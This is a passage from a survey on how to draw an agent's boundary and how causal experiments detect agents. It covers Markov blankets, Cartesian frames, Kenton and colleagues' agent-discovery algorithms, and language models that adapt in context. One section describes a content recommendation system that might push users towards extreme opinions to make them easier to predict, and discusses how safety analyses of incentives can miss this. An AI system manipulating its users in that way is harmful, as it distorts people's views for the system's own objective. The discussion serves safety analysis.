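*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* explicitly sets aside the question of where the boundary lies. It distinguishes the regress about who draws the boundary from the regress about what starts an action, and tries to stop only the second. In its model, a system has high-level states, such as beliefs and desires, that follow their own laws. When one of these states changes, feedback control adjusts the physical parts until they match it, which is how an action begins. The model can explain how an action starts inside a system only after someone has specified what is inside. If the boundary excluded the high-level states, the same change would count as an outside influence.

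### Markov blankets

Another proposal is to find the boundary statistically. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 as a tool for reasoning about networks of variables. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes all the remaining ones irrelevant to predicting it. In a network without loops, it consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

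In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) explain Markov blankets with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. A neighbour, John, phones the owner if he hears it, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent. The blanket of John's call consists of the alarm and his tinnitus. Given the state of both, knowing that there was a burglar does not help predict whether he will call. The blanket of the movement consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because it could also explain the alarm, so if the alarm rang without a surge, movement is more likely.

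The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used Markov blankets to mark the physical boundary of living things. In their account, an organism's sensory and active states form a blanket between its internal states and the outside world. If this worked, researchers could find an agent's boundary by measuring which things are statistically independent of each other, and the result would not depend on the observer's interests.

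Bruineberg and colleagues object that this confuses two concepts. What they call a "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a model that helps a researcher make inferences, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a feature of the world. Moving from the first to the second requires extra philosophical premises, which the mathematics does not provide, however successful it is. They also point out that modellers choose their variables partly to suit their question. If the alarm network had included the batteries in the neighbours' phones, for example, the blanket of John's call would have been larger.

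The mouse on ice shows the same dependence. In its causal graph, the mouse's choice affects its position and its position affects its utility, so the position's blanket consists of the choice and the utility. If the modeller adds a variable for the cheese's location, with an arrow to the utility, that variable joins the blanket, even though the mouse, the ice and the cheese are the same as before. Having a blanket also isn't enough to make something an agent, since John's phone call has one.

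Several published replies to Bruineberg and colleagues dispute how sharp the distinction is or what follows from it. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about the world from a modelling tool, but see a continuum between the two uses. *There is no "inference within a model"* argues that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the head. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) places the boundary in the agent's own understanding. To work out what its actions caused, a thinking system has to represent the world and its own boundary with it. This would be a different kind of self-drawn boundary from a membrane, and a robot could have one.

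### Comparing boundaries with Cartesian frames

We can precisely compare different boundaries between an agent and its environment, even without a way to find the correct one. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced Cartesian frames for this purpose in 2020. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a rule that determines which world results from each pairing. A table can represent the frame, with a row for each option, a column for each environment, and the resulting world in each cell.

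Suppose a "world" records which square the mouse ends up in and which square holds the cheese. If the mouse's feet are part of the environment, the table has two rows, for choosing left and choosing right, and four columns, because the mouse may or may not slip and the cheese may be in either square. If the feet are part of the agent, the rows are the two squares where the mouse can end up, and there are only two columns, one for each location of the cheese.

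An agent can ensure an outcome if some row produces it in every column. The mouse can ensure that it ends up on the right with its feet inside the agent, but not with them outside, because it then slips in two of the four columns. Garrabrant also defines maps between frames. Here a map runs from the feet-outside frame to the feet-inside frame but not back, which formally expresses that the feet-inside agent is more powerful. The frames contain no probabilities, so they do not yield the figures of 0.70 and 0.90, and they do not determine which frame is right.

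### The boundary of a language-model agent

These choices also arise in describing an AI system built on a language model as an agent. At the system's core are the model's weights, numbers fixed by training that are used to turn a sequence of text into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model together with an "execution harness", the software that runs it. The harness controls what information the model receives, assembles its context, repeats the cycle of thinking and acting, carries out its actions, stores its files and notes, and checks its work. A company then offers the model and harness as a service, with its own staff, monitoring and updates.

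| What is inside the boundary | Inputs | Outputs | What carries over between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Text | Probabilities for the next piece of text | Nothing, since the weights stay fixed |
| The weights and the harness | A user's task, files, results from tools | Commands, edits, replies | Notes, files, a record of the task |
| The whole deployed service | Requests from many users, reports of faults | Finished work, refusals, new versions | Accounts, logs, changes to the model and harness |

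Guo and colleagues choose the middle row, because the weights alone do not determine what the system observes, which actions it may take or how it recovers from mistakes. They do not count a single call to a model as an agent, because it does not form a continuing loop with an environment. As evidence that the harness matters, they cite SWE-agent, where redesigning the interface between the model and the computer substantially improved results on a test of software repair without changing the model.

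Whether a better harness improves the agent or its environment depends on where the boundary is drawn. A model might fix a certain kind of bug in 60% of its attempts. One harness tests each fix and allows up to three attempts. If the attempts are independent and the tests catch every failure, the system succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Another harness allows only one attempt, so the system succeeds 60% of the time. Someone who draws the boundary around the weights will say that the same agent does better in a more forgiving environment, while someone who includes the harness will say that the first agent is better than the second. They agree about the success rates, but a claim such as "this agent fixes 94% of bugs" misleads anyone who assumes it describes the weights and will hold in a different harness.

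Even the boundary around a language model's weights is less clear than it looks. The weights determine probabilities for the next piece of text, and a separate routine, the sampler, uses those probabilities to pick one at random. An unlucky pick can result in a wrong command to a tool. This error comes from the environment if the sampler is outside the boundary, but it is the agent's mistake if the sampler is inside.

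The widest boundary includes the processes that change the system over time. Kenton and colleagues hold that a policy produced by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has stopped, because it no longer adapts when the effects of its actions change. They do count the training process as an agent. A service whose engineers retrain its model after failures could therefore be an agent even if the model's frozen weights are not. But the engineers would be doing much of the adapting, so classifying the service as an agent would not show that the model adapts.

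Barandiaran and colleagues would presumably reject the first two boundaries, since neither the weights nor the harness produces and repairs itself. The service comes closer, because the company behind it replaces its own parts and depends on revenue to keep going. If that is enough for a system to define its own boundary, then the system is the whole company, including its people, and the language model is one of its components.

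## How can experiments on a causal model find an agent?

A boundary alone cannot separate agents from other things, since a rock has as clear a boundary as a mouse. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues instead define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

Their example is a firm that sets a price to maximise profit. Suppose it makes mugs for £2 each and sells 100 − 10P mugs a day at a price of £P. Its daily profit is (P − 2)(100 − 10P), which is highest at £6. If customers became more sensitive to price, so that the firm sold only 100 − 20P mugs a day, it would sell none at £6. A firm that found this out would cut its price to £3.50.

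By contrast, the rock that blocks a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, and the water would flow past it. The firm's price and the rock's size are both optimal for something, but only the price is set because of the effects it would have.

The test is fair only if the system can find out what has changed. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to recognise as agents partly because we can tell them about the change. A thermostat fails the test because its rule would stay the same if the heater began to cool the room, but a thermostat considered together with its designers may pass.

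### Turning mechanisms into variables

The ordinary causal graph of the mouse on ice has no variables for how slippery the ice is or where the cheese usually lies, and an experimenter needs to change both. A mechanised causal graph adds such variables by giving each ordinary variable one mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes.

| Ordinary variable | Mechanism variable | Starting value |
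|---|---|---|
| Choice (left or right) | The mouse's decision rule | Always right |
| Position (left or right) | p, the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose | 0.75 |
| Utility (1 for reaching the cheese, otherwise 0) | q, the probability that the cheese is on the right | 0.9 |

An arrow runs from each mechanism variable to its ordinary variable. Arrows can also run between mechanism variables, and these reveal agents. If the mouse learns that q has changed and adapts its decision rule, an arrow runs from q to the decision rule. No arrow runs the other way, because the mouse's habits don't affect where the cheese is.

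The arrow from q to the decision rule seems to run backwards in time, since the mouse chooses first and finds the cheese afterwards. Kenton and colleagues compare it to Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past. They also show how such an arrow can arise without anything strange happening, using a learner that repeatedly chooses between slot machines:

1. The odds in the first round affect the learner's first reward, which affects its policy in the second round.
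2. Leaving the first choice and the first reward out of the graph turns this chain into a direct arrow from the first round's odds to the second round's policy.
3. Merging the two rounds then gives one variable for the odds and one for the policy, with an arrow from the odds to the policy.

Kenton and colleagues adapted their graphs from an early version of the work in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which deals with situations involving several decision-makers. In these situations, one player's best rule often depends on the rule another player follows. Two rival firms, for example, may each choose a pricing rule based on the other's. Arrows can therefore form loops between mechanism variables, but not between ordinary variables.

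### Before and after the policy

Hammond and colleagues also distinguish interventions by whether they happen before or after the agents choose their policies. Agents can take a pre-policy intervention into account when they choose, but a post-policy intervention leaves their policies unchanged, even if those policies no longer make sense. In a mechanised graph, changing a mechanism variable is a pre-policy intervention, and changing an ordinary variable is a post-policy one.

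This distinction is easiest to see if the mouse goes onto the ice repeatedly and learns from earlier rounds. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that q is 0.1 in every round, a mouse that learns this will switch to going left and reach the cheese 70% of the time. If the experimenter instead lets the mouse finish learning with q at 0.9 and then moves the cheese so that q is 0.1 for a single round, the mouse will still go right and have only a 30% chance of reaching the cheese. Even a perfectly rational mouse would do this, so its failure to respond in that round doesn't show whether it is an agent.

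Measuring a mechanism variable also takes many rounds. To observe the mouse's decision rule, an experimenter has to wait until the mouse has stopped learning and then record many choices. An exact measurement would take infinitely many.

### Drawing the arrows

Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm finds the arrows by a method they call leave-one-out causal discovery. To find out whether an arrow runs from one variable to another, the experimenter does the following:

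1. Fix every variable except these two by intervening on it.
2. Set the first variable to one value and then to another.
3. Check whether the probabilities of the second variable's values differ.
4. Repeat with other values, and draw an arrow if there is a difference in any of the comparisons.

Fixing the other variables blocks indirect influence. If the experimenter holds the mouse's position fixed, for example, changing its choice no longer affects its utility, so there is no arrow from choice to utility.

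The mouse's graph has six variables and therefore 30 ordered pairs to test. Seven of them get an arrow: two between ordinary variables, three from mechanism variables to their ordinary variables, and two between mechanism variables. To see where the last two come from, it helps to have a formula. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and choosing left gets it with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The first minus the second is

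(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The mouse should go right if this difference is positive and left if it is negative. With p at 0.75 and q at 0.9, the difference is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it goes right. Moving the cheese so that q is 0.1 makes the difference −0.4 and flips the decision rule, so there is an arrow from q to the rule. Making the ice slippery enough that p is 0.25 also gives −0.4, so there is an arrow from p to the rule too.

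If p falls only from 0.75 to 0.6, the ice is more slippery but going right is still better, so a rational mouse won't change its rule. An experimenter who tried only small changes like this would miss the arrow.

In a discussion of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but for each pair the procedure as written also goes through the possible settings of the other variables. With 20 variables that take two values each, there are 380 pairs and 262,144 settings per pair, or about 100 million comparisons. According to the paper, faster methods exist, but they usually need further assumptions.

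### Which arrows point to a goal

Two arrows now lead to the mouse's decision rule, one from the slipperiness of the ice and one from the location of the cheese. The mouse cares about the ice only because slipping affects whether it gets the cheese. To tell the two arrows apart, the experimenter must cut causal links in the mouse's environment and check which changes the mouse still responds to.

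Kenton and colleagues do this with a structural mechanism intervention, which changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its direct causes. For example, setting q to 0.5 makes the cheese equally likely to be on either side, so the mouse's utility no longer depends on its position. Setting p to 0.5 makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. These are pre-policy interventions, so the mouse has a chance to learn about them.

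An arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism in at least some cases after the experimenter has stopped W from affecting anything else in the graph.
- V's mechanism never responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has stopped V from affecting anything else in the graph.

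The first condition picks out variables that matter for their own sake. The second requires the response to occur because of V's effects. Suppose the mouse's graph also included the weather. A warmer climate would change how slippery the floor is, but would do so even if the mouse's position had no effect on anything, so the second condition prevents the algorithm from treating the mouse's position as a decision made by the ice.

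The table shows the four results that matter for the mouse.

| Setting held fixed | Change | Mouse's response | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75 | q from 0.9 to 0.1 | Switches from right to left | An arrow runs from the cheese's location to the decision rule |
| q = 0.9 | p from 0.75 to 0.25 | Switches from right to left | An arrow runs from the slipperiness to the decision rule |
| q = 0.5, so position does not affect utility | p from 0.75 to 0.25 | None | The arrow from the slipperiness is not terminal |
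| p = 0.5, so choice does not affect position | q from 0.9 to 0.1 | None | The arrow from the cheese's location meets the second condition |

The arrow from the cheese's location meets the first condition because utility has no effects in the graph to disconnect. It is therefore a terminal edge. The formula explains both results in which the mouse does nothing. If either p or q is 0.5, one factor is zero, and the two choices are equally good whatever the other factor is.

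The second condition also has to hold for other ways of disconnecting the mouse's choice from its position. For example, a conveyor belt that always carried the mouse to the right-hand square would make the choice as pointless as completely unpredictable ice would.

### From arrows to agents

Algorithm 2 turns the labelled arrows into a game graph, which marks each ordinary variable as a decision, a utility or a chance event. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge starts from its mechanism. The rest are chance events. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges, followed in either direction, connects their mechanisms.

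The mouse's graph has just one terminal edge, from the mechanism for utility to the decision rule. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, its position is a chance event, and getting the cheese is the utility of the single agent that makes the decision. The experimenter inferred these labels from the mouse's responses.

The clockwork toy's decision rule would stay the same in all of these experiments, so no arrow would lead to the rule and the algorithm would find no agent. The same is true of the rock in the pipe.

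Kenton and colleagues give a general example without agents, in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. No mechanism responds to any other, so Algorithm 1 draws no arrows between mechanism variables. Algorithm 2 then labels all three variables as chance events and returns an ordinary causal graph. This check is important because a definition that implied a decision-maker in every causal chain would be useless.

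### What the correctness theorem assumes

Theorem 1 of the paper covers systems that satisfy five assumptions. For these systems, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 recovers the true game graph, including the arrows, the labels and which decisions belong to which agent. In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Causal paths from decisions to utilities connect everything that belongs to the same agent, and do not connect it to anything that belongs to another agent.
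2. Every agent plays optimally in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
3. An agent that has several equally good decision rules always picks among them in the same order of preference.
4. Terminal edges point only to the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

In the proof, the experimenter takes a decision and a utility that it affects, and uses Assumption 5 to make each variable on the path between them copy the one before. The utility is then 1 if the decision is 1 and 0 if the decision is 0, so by Assumption 2 the agent chooses 1. If the experimenter reverses the last step, 0 becomes the better choice and the agent switches. This reveals an arrow from the utility's mechanism to the decision rule. If the experimenter instead disconnects the decision from its effects, all the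 agent's options become equally good, and by Assumption 3 the agent doesn't switch without a reason, so the arrow is terminal.

Assumption 2 is very demanding. If p is 0.51 and q is 0.9, going right reaches the cheese with probability 0.508 and going left with probability 0.492, so a perfectly rational mouse would always go right. A real mouse would probably never notice the difference, because detecting it by trial and error, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing it, would take about 15,000 tries on each side.

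The experimenter can avoid this problem by using larger changes. Kenton and colleagues say that Algorithm 2 can find a decision under much weaker conditions, though it may then also label some non-decisions as decisions. The graph has to include the agent's utility or a variable on the path to it, and that variable has to matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter also needs an intervention that changes the best policy and that the agent can respond to.

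Assumption 3 is a real constraint on animals and learning algorithms. Suppose q is 0.5, so the mouse has no reason to prefer either side, and it happens to drift from right to left just as the experimenter changes the ice. Algorithm 1 will record a response and may represent the mouse as caring about its position for its own sake. If the mouse drifts in the same way while p is 0.5 and the experimenter is moving the cheese, the algorithm will remove the label from the only terminal edge and identify no agent.

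Assumption 5 is demanding. For the mouse's position, the experimenter needs one floor on which the mouse always goes the way it chose, one on which it always goes the opposite way, one on which it always ends up on the left, and one on which it always ends up on the right. This is easy in a simulation. For the firm, the experimenter would have to be able to make customers respond to prices in any way at all, including buying more mugs as the price rises, and give the firm a chance to learn how they respond.

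Together with optimal play, this requirement makes a negative result hard to interpret. A system that doesn't respond to a change may not be an agent, or it may not have found out about the change yet. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, suggest extending the framework to interventions on different timescales. For example, a person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur.

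Kenton and colleagues regard Assumption 1 as the one that rules out the most interesting cases, and they give two examples of what happens without it. In the first, a person and a robot each make two decisions and share a single utility, but only the person knows what the person wants. Algorithm 1 draws the right arrows, but Algorithm 2 assigns all four decisions to one agent because they all serve the same utility.

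In the second example, an agent's decision doesn't directly affect its own utility. Suppose a judge decides which style of painting will win a prize, and an artist decides which style to paint. Both decisions affect the artist's winnings, but only the artist's decision directly affects how much the judge enjoys the exhibition. The judge can influence this enjoyment only by changing how the artist decides, and Assumptions 2 and 3 exclude such strategies. The algorithm therefore labels the judge's decision as a chance event and fails to identify the judge as an agent.

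Theorem 1 also assumes that the system already contains optimising agents, and guarantees that the experiments will find them. If the assumptions fail, the theorem doesn't prove that whatever the procedure labels an agent is one. That conclusion requires accepting the definition itself, which rests on cases like the firm and the rock.

### Finding mechanisms in a physical system

Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, raised a more basic difficulty in the Alignment Forum discussion. The procedure works well once someone has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but a physical system doesn't come with this division. Carey doubted that there are objectively right answers to questions such as whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, or whether an ant decides to fight because something in it represents a desire to save its queen. He concluded that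 the paper under discussion clarifies the concept of an agent but doesn't give a full procedure for identifying one.

Tom Everitt, a co-author of *Discovering Agents*, agreed that the method depends on the division between ordinary variables and mechanisms, but pointed to the slot-machine example. If a situation repeats, one can start from the ordinary variables alone and derive the mechanisms from how one round affects the next. Everitt also replied that the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution.

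The first reply works for a mouse that plays many rounds but is less helpful for a system that acts only once. The second counts very many things as agents, since natural selection has shaped every part of every organism. Everitt wanted to add a notion of "proper agents", which can adapt without repeating the process that made them. Humans would qualify, but the ant probably wouldn't.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) similarly object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. They also call the algorithm theoretical and say that people can't apply it in practice. Everitt had already said in the forum discussion that the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, and that it was almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms existed. That is a reasonable defence of the definition, but the experiments remain mostly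 thought experiments for now.

### When mechanisms depend on each other

The definition also has a consequence for causal research beyond the study of agents. Many machine learning methods rely on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. In a standard example, countries differ in how much of their land is at high altitude, but the physical relationship between altitude and air temperature is the same everywhere.

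The mouse example violates both parts of the principle. Changing the cheese's usual location changes the mouse's decision rule. Someone who knows the ice is usually safe and sees the mouse always go right can infer that the cheese is usually on the right. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for any mechanism that is an agent's decision rule, or that affects which decision rule is best for an agent. They expect this to be a problem for sociological data and for data that reinforcement learning systems produce during training. Algorithm 1 might help researchers find where the principle fails.

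Adaptation causes the same problem in biology. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) examines the standard assumption that an intervention changes only the mechanisms it targets. One of its examples of a system that can break this assumption is a virus that adapts to a vaccine. Under the causal definition, a population of viruses that evolves this way might well count as an agent. It adapts because some variants reproduce more than others, and it would stop adapting if the differences between variants no longer affected reproduction. This fits Everitt's view that evolution itself makes decisions, though critics may conclude that the definition is too broad.

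But dependence between mechanisms is not enough to make something a decision, and overlooking this can lead to mistakes about safety. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommendation system that might push its users towards extreme opinions, because extreme users are easier to predict. Everitt and other researchers had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, instead of for actual clicks. The game graph then contains no path from the recommendations through the user's changed opinions to the system's utility, so the system seems to have no incentive to change anyone's mind.

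The mechanised graph shows that whether the proposal is sound depends on where the user model came from. If engineers trained it on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model's predictions, which change the system's policy. The system is then adapting to how it influences people, which the proposal was supposed to prevent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis of a game graph is reliable only if no arrows lead to the mechanisms of non-decision variables. The original proposal may still be sound if the predictions come from a different procedure.

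### Later extensions

Some later work is about what an agent must know to adapt. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about an agent that is told which intervention applies and then picks a policy. The agent's regret is the gap between the utility it gets and the most it could have got. If the cheese moves so that q is 0.1, a mouse that still goes right has a regret of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. According to the theorem, an agent that keeps its regret low across a wide enough range of interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment.

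Behaviour can reveal such knowledge. Suppose the mouse could also leave by a side door that leads to cheese with a known probability. If it takes the door whenever this probability is above 0.70 and otherwise goes right, it acts as though it knows what going right is worth. The theorem therefore connects Kenton and colleagues' definition, which concerns only behaviour, with what goes on inside the agent. However, the theorem applies to agents that adapt well, whereas a system can pass the causal test by adapting in just a few cases.

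*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) refines the distinction between pre-policy and post-policy interventions by allowing some agents to know about an intervention while others don't. For example, an experimenter could move the cheese and let only one of two mice find out. The paper also proves that every causal intervention on a game is a combination of four basic types.

Jørgensen and colleagues change how the graphs represent goals by treating a utility as a function of other variables instead of as a separate variable. Suppose one person wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. Their utilities are opposites by definition, and neither causes the other, so a causal graph with a separate variable for each would misrepresent their relationship.

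They also applied their version to a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen gains from their own country's pollution up to a point but suffers from the world total. The researchers made citizens less keen on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and worked out how the votes would change if every citizen responded optimally to everyone else. They then tested whether they could predict the results by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility function. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicts the original level of pollution.

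| Voting method | How it works | Error when treating countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Voters pay for the cost their vote imposes on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median voting | The middle vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as an agent cut the error by 95% under the first method and by 89% under median voting, but raised it by 9% when a random citizen decided. This makes sense because a country whose policy depends on a lottery has no stable preferences for the model to learn. The result gives the causal approach a practical use, since predicting five countries is much easier than predicting 1,000 citizens. But the simulated citizens always play optimally, so the experiment doesn't test whether the approach would work for real voters.

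## What happens to the causal verdict when the variables change?

The procedure for discovering agents starts from a list of variables that someone has to write. For the mouse on ice, the list had three ordinary variables: choice, position and utility. If one of them is missing, the same experiments on the mouse produce different labels.

Suppose the modeller leaves out the utility, so the graph no longer includes whether the mouse gets the cheese. The cheese is still on the right nine times in ten. The experimenter then lowers the mouse's chance of ending up on the side it chose from 0.75 to 0.25. The mouse switches from right to left, because choosing left is now the best way to end up on the right. Nothing in the graph depends on position any more, so the arrow from the ice to the decision rule is now a terminal edge, and the algorithm labels position as the utility.

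If the modeller leaves out the choice instead, the mechanism variable for position becomes the overall probability that the mouse ends up on the right. This probability is 0.75 while the cheese is usually on the right, and it falls to 0.25 once the mouse learns that the cheese is usually on the left. Position now responds to the cheese's location, so the algorithm labels it a decision.

| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
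|---|---|---|
| Choice, position, reaching the cheese | Choice | Reaching the cheese |
| Choice, position | Choice | Position |
| Position, reaching the cheese | Position | Reaching the cheese |

Kenton and colleagues find that if a utility is missing from the graph, the algorithm labels its direct causes as utilities, and if a decision is missing, it labels the variables that the decision directly affects as decisions. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. If the graph leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, since the workshop would have built a different one if people measured temperature on another scale. If it leaves out whether the reading is correct,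 the thermometer becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable and conclude that "what is a decision or a utility node is frame-dependent".

Each of the smaller graphs is accurate about the experiments it covers but can mislead anyone who uses it to predict the results of others. Someone who has only the graph of choice and position would say that the mouse wants to be on the right, and would be surprised to see it go left when the cheese moved. In a safety analysis, the same mistake would be to treat a means to a system's final goal as the final goal itself.

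Changing the variables can also make an agent disappear. MacDermott and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a graph that covers only the sprinkler and the grass, but he may have agency in one that includes his walks around the garden. Using fewer, coarser variables can leave a model with no agents. A modeller who records only whether the mouse has left the middle square will see it leave every time, wherever the cheese is, and will find no agent. This contradicts what Kenton expected in a reply to a reader of the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, which was that coarser variables would not affect whether a system contains any agents. Kenton had no results on this.

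### One agent or two

The number of agents can also change. Actor-critic methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, divide a learner into two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those estimates to choose an action. Kenton and colleagues treat each part as having its own utility. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the action it takes, and the critic's utility falls with the square of the gap between that estimate and the actual reward.

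Suppose a robot mouse has an actor that chooses a side based on a critic's estimates. On the usual ice, a critic that has tried both sides estimates 0.70 for going right and 0.30 for going left, so the actor goes right. The experimenter then makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on its chosen side only a quarter of the time. If the experimenter holds the critic's estimates fixed, the actor still goes right, although the mouse now reaches the cheese only 30% of the time. If the critic can learn, its estimates change to 0.30 for right and 0.70 for left, and the actor goes left. The graph therefore has an arrow from the ice to the critic's rule, but no direct arrow from the ice to the actor's rule. The algorithm finds two agents because the terminal edges link the actor only to the critic's estimate and the critic only to its own accuracy.

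A coarser graph contains only the action, the position and the reward. It omits the critic, which therefore cannot be held fixed. As a result, the action responds directly to the ice, and the algorithm finds a single agent, whose utility is the reward.

Kenton and colleagues compare these with a third graph, which includes both parts but treats only the critic as an agent. Paul Christiano had pointed out that this graph looks reasonable but leads to a false conclusion. In a standard analysis, a single agent has an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility. The state and the reward don't lie on such a path in this graph, so the analysis implies that the critic has no incentive to control them.

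| Graph | Agents | What it implies about the state and the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with actor and critic as agents | 2 | The standard analysis for single agents doesn't apply |
| Detailed, with only the critic as an agent | 1 | The system isn't trying to influence either |
| Coarse | 1 | The system is trying to influence both |

The implication in the middle row is false, because the whole system learns to act in ways that bring reward. The other two graphs are correct, but the coarse one is more useful for predicting what the system will try to change. Kenton and colleagues say that drawing the same conclusion from the detailed graph would require a new concept of incentives that covers influence the two parts exert jointly.

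### The thermostat with its designers

The thermostat fails the test alone but passes together with its designers, so the verdict can change while the variables stay the same. If someone replaces a home's heater with a unit that cools, the thermostat still switches the unit on at 18°C, the room gets colder, and the unit stays on. If the designers had known before building the thermostat that the unit would cool, they would have made it switch the unit on when the room was too warm.

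Both experiments use the room temperature, the switch and the unit. They differ in when the change happens and who can learn about it. A description of the test therefore has to specify the interventions as well as the variables.

Kenton and colleagues argue that a search for goal-directed behaviour often has to include the creation process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. Oddly, this means that identical objects can get different verdicts. Suppose a plumber cuts a stone to block a pipe, and an identical stone rolls into another pipe by chance. The first stone passes the test together with the plumber, who would have cut a bigger one for a wider pipe. The second doesn't pass, because it has no maker to include. This difference reasonably explains why each stone has the size it does, but it doesn't imply that the first stone will do anything the second won't,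 because the plumber did all the adapting.

For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count a training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces. A robot mouse that has learned to go right and then stops learning will still go right after the cheese moves left, but retraining would make it go left.

A frozen policy that can see the cheese is a harder case. If it always heads for the cheese, it goes right 90% of the time when the cheese is usually on the right and 10% of the time when it is usually on the left. In a graph that leaves out what the policy sees, its behaviour appears to adapt. But it would still head for the cheese if the ice were so slippery that its choices had no effect on where it ended up. Its response therefore isn't due to the effects of its actions, and the arrow isn't terminal. On ice that carries it to the opposite side three times out of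 four, it would still head for the cheese and reach it only one time in four, although heading the other way would succeed three times in four.

To pass, a frozen policy would also have to respond to changes in the ice. It could do this without further training if it had learned to work out how slippery the floor was from its last few steps.

### Language models that adapt in context

Language models can adapt in much this way. Their weights usually stay fixed during use, but their behaviour depends on the context, which is the text they receive, including instructions and a record of earlier attempts. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of systems that learn from feedback in their context, notes that language models adapt in these settings without changes to their weights. MacDermott and colleagues place language models on Dennett's scale, which separates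 agents that adapt by evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. They think language models probably reach the highest level, learning from others, partly because people can teach them in a prompt.

The clearest evidence comes from telling models that the consequences of their actions have changed. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that a model had solved by typing commands into a computer, kept the goal the same, and changed something the solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. The average success rate of seven models on 140 tasks fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. When the instructions stated the change without advising how to handle it, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance. The researchers kept only tasks on which the original solution no longer worked, and the models rarely succeeded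 by avoiding the changed part, so most successes required different behaviour.

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) had models work through series of related tasks and learn only from their own attempts and the resulting feedback. Keeping this experience in the context raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4% without changing the models' weights.

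A model can notice a change without responding to it. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised undisclosed changes about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts, but Grok-4.20 did so in 47.1%.

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, changed the stakes instead. Six models played poker against copies of themselves, starting with 1,000 chips each, while the main forced bet rose from 10 chips to 200. Five entered fewer hands and raised less often. Gemini-3.1-Pro's play hardly changed, but it already entered few hands, so this is weak evidence that it ignores consequences.

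Two other results count against treating every such response as a sign of agency. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying all the payoffs in a game by ten changed how often five commercial models cooperated, even though this doesn't change any player's best response. Kenton and colleagues' correctness theorem assumes that agents never switch without a reason, so an experimenter who relied on it could mistake sensitivity to the size of a number for a response to consequences.

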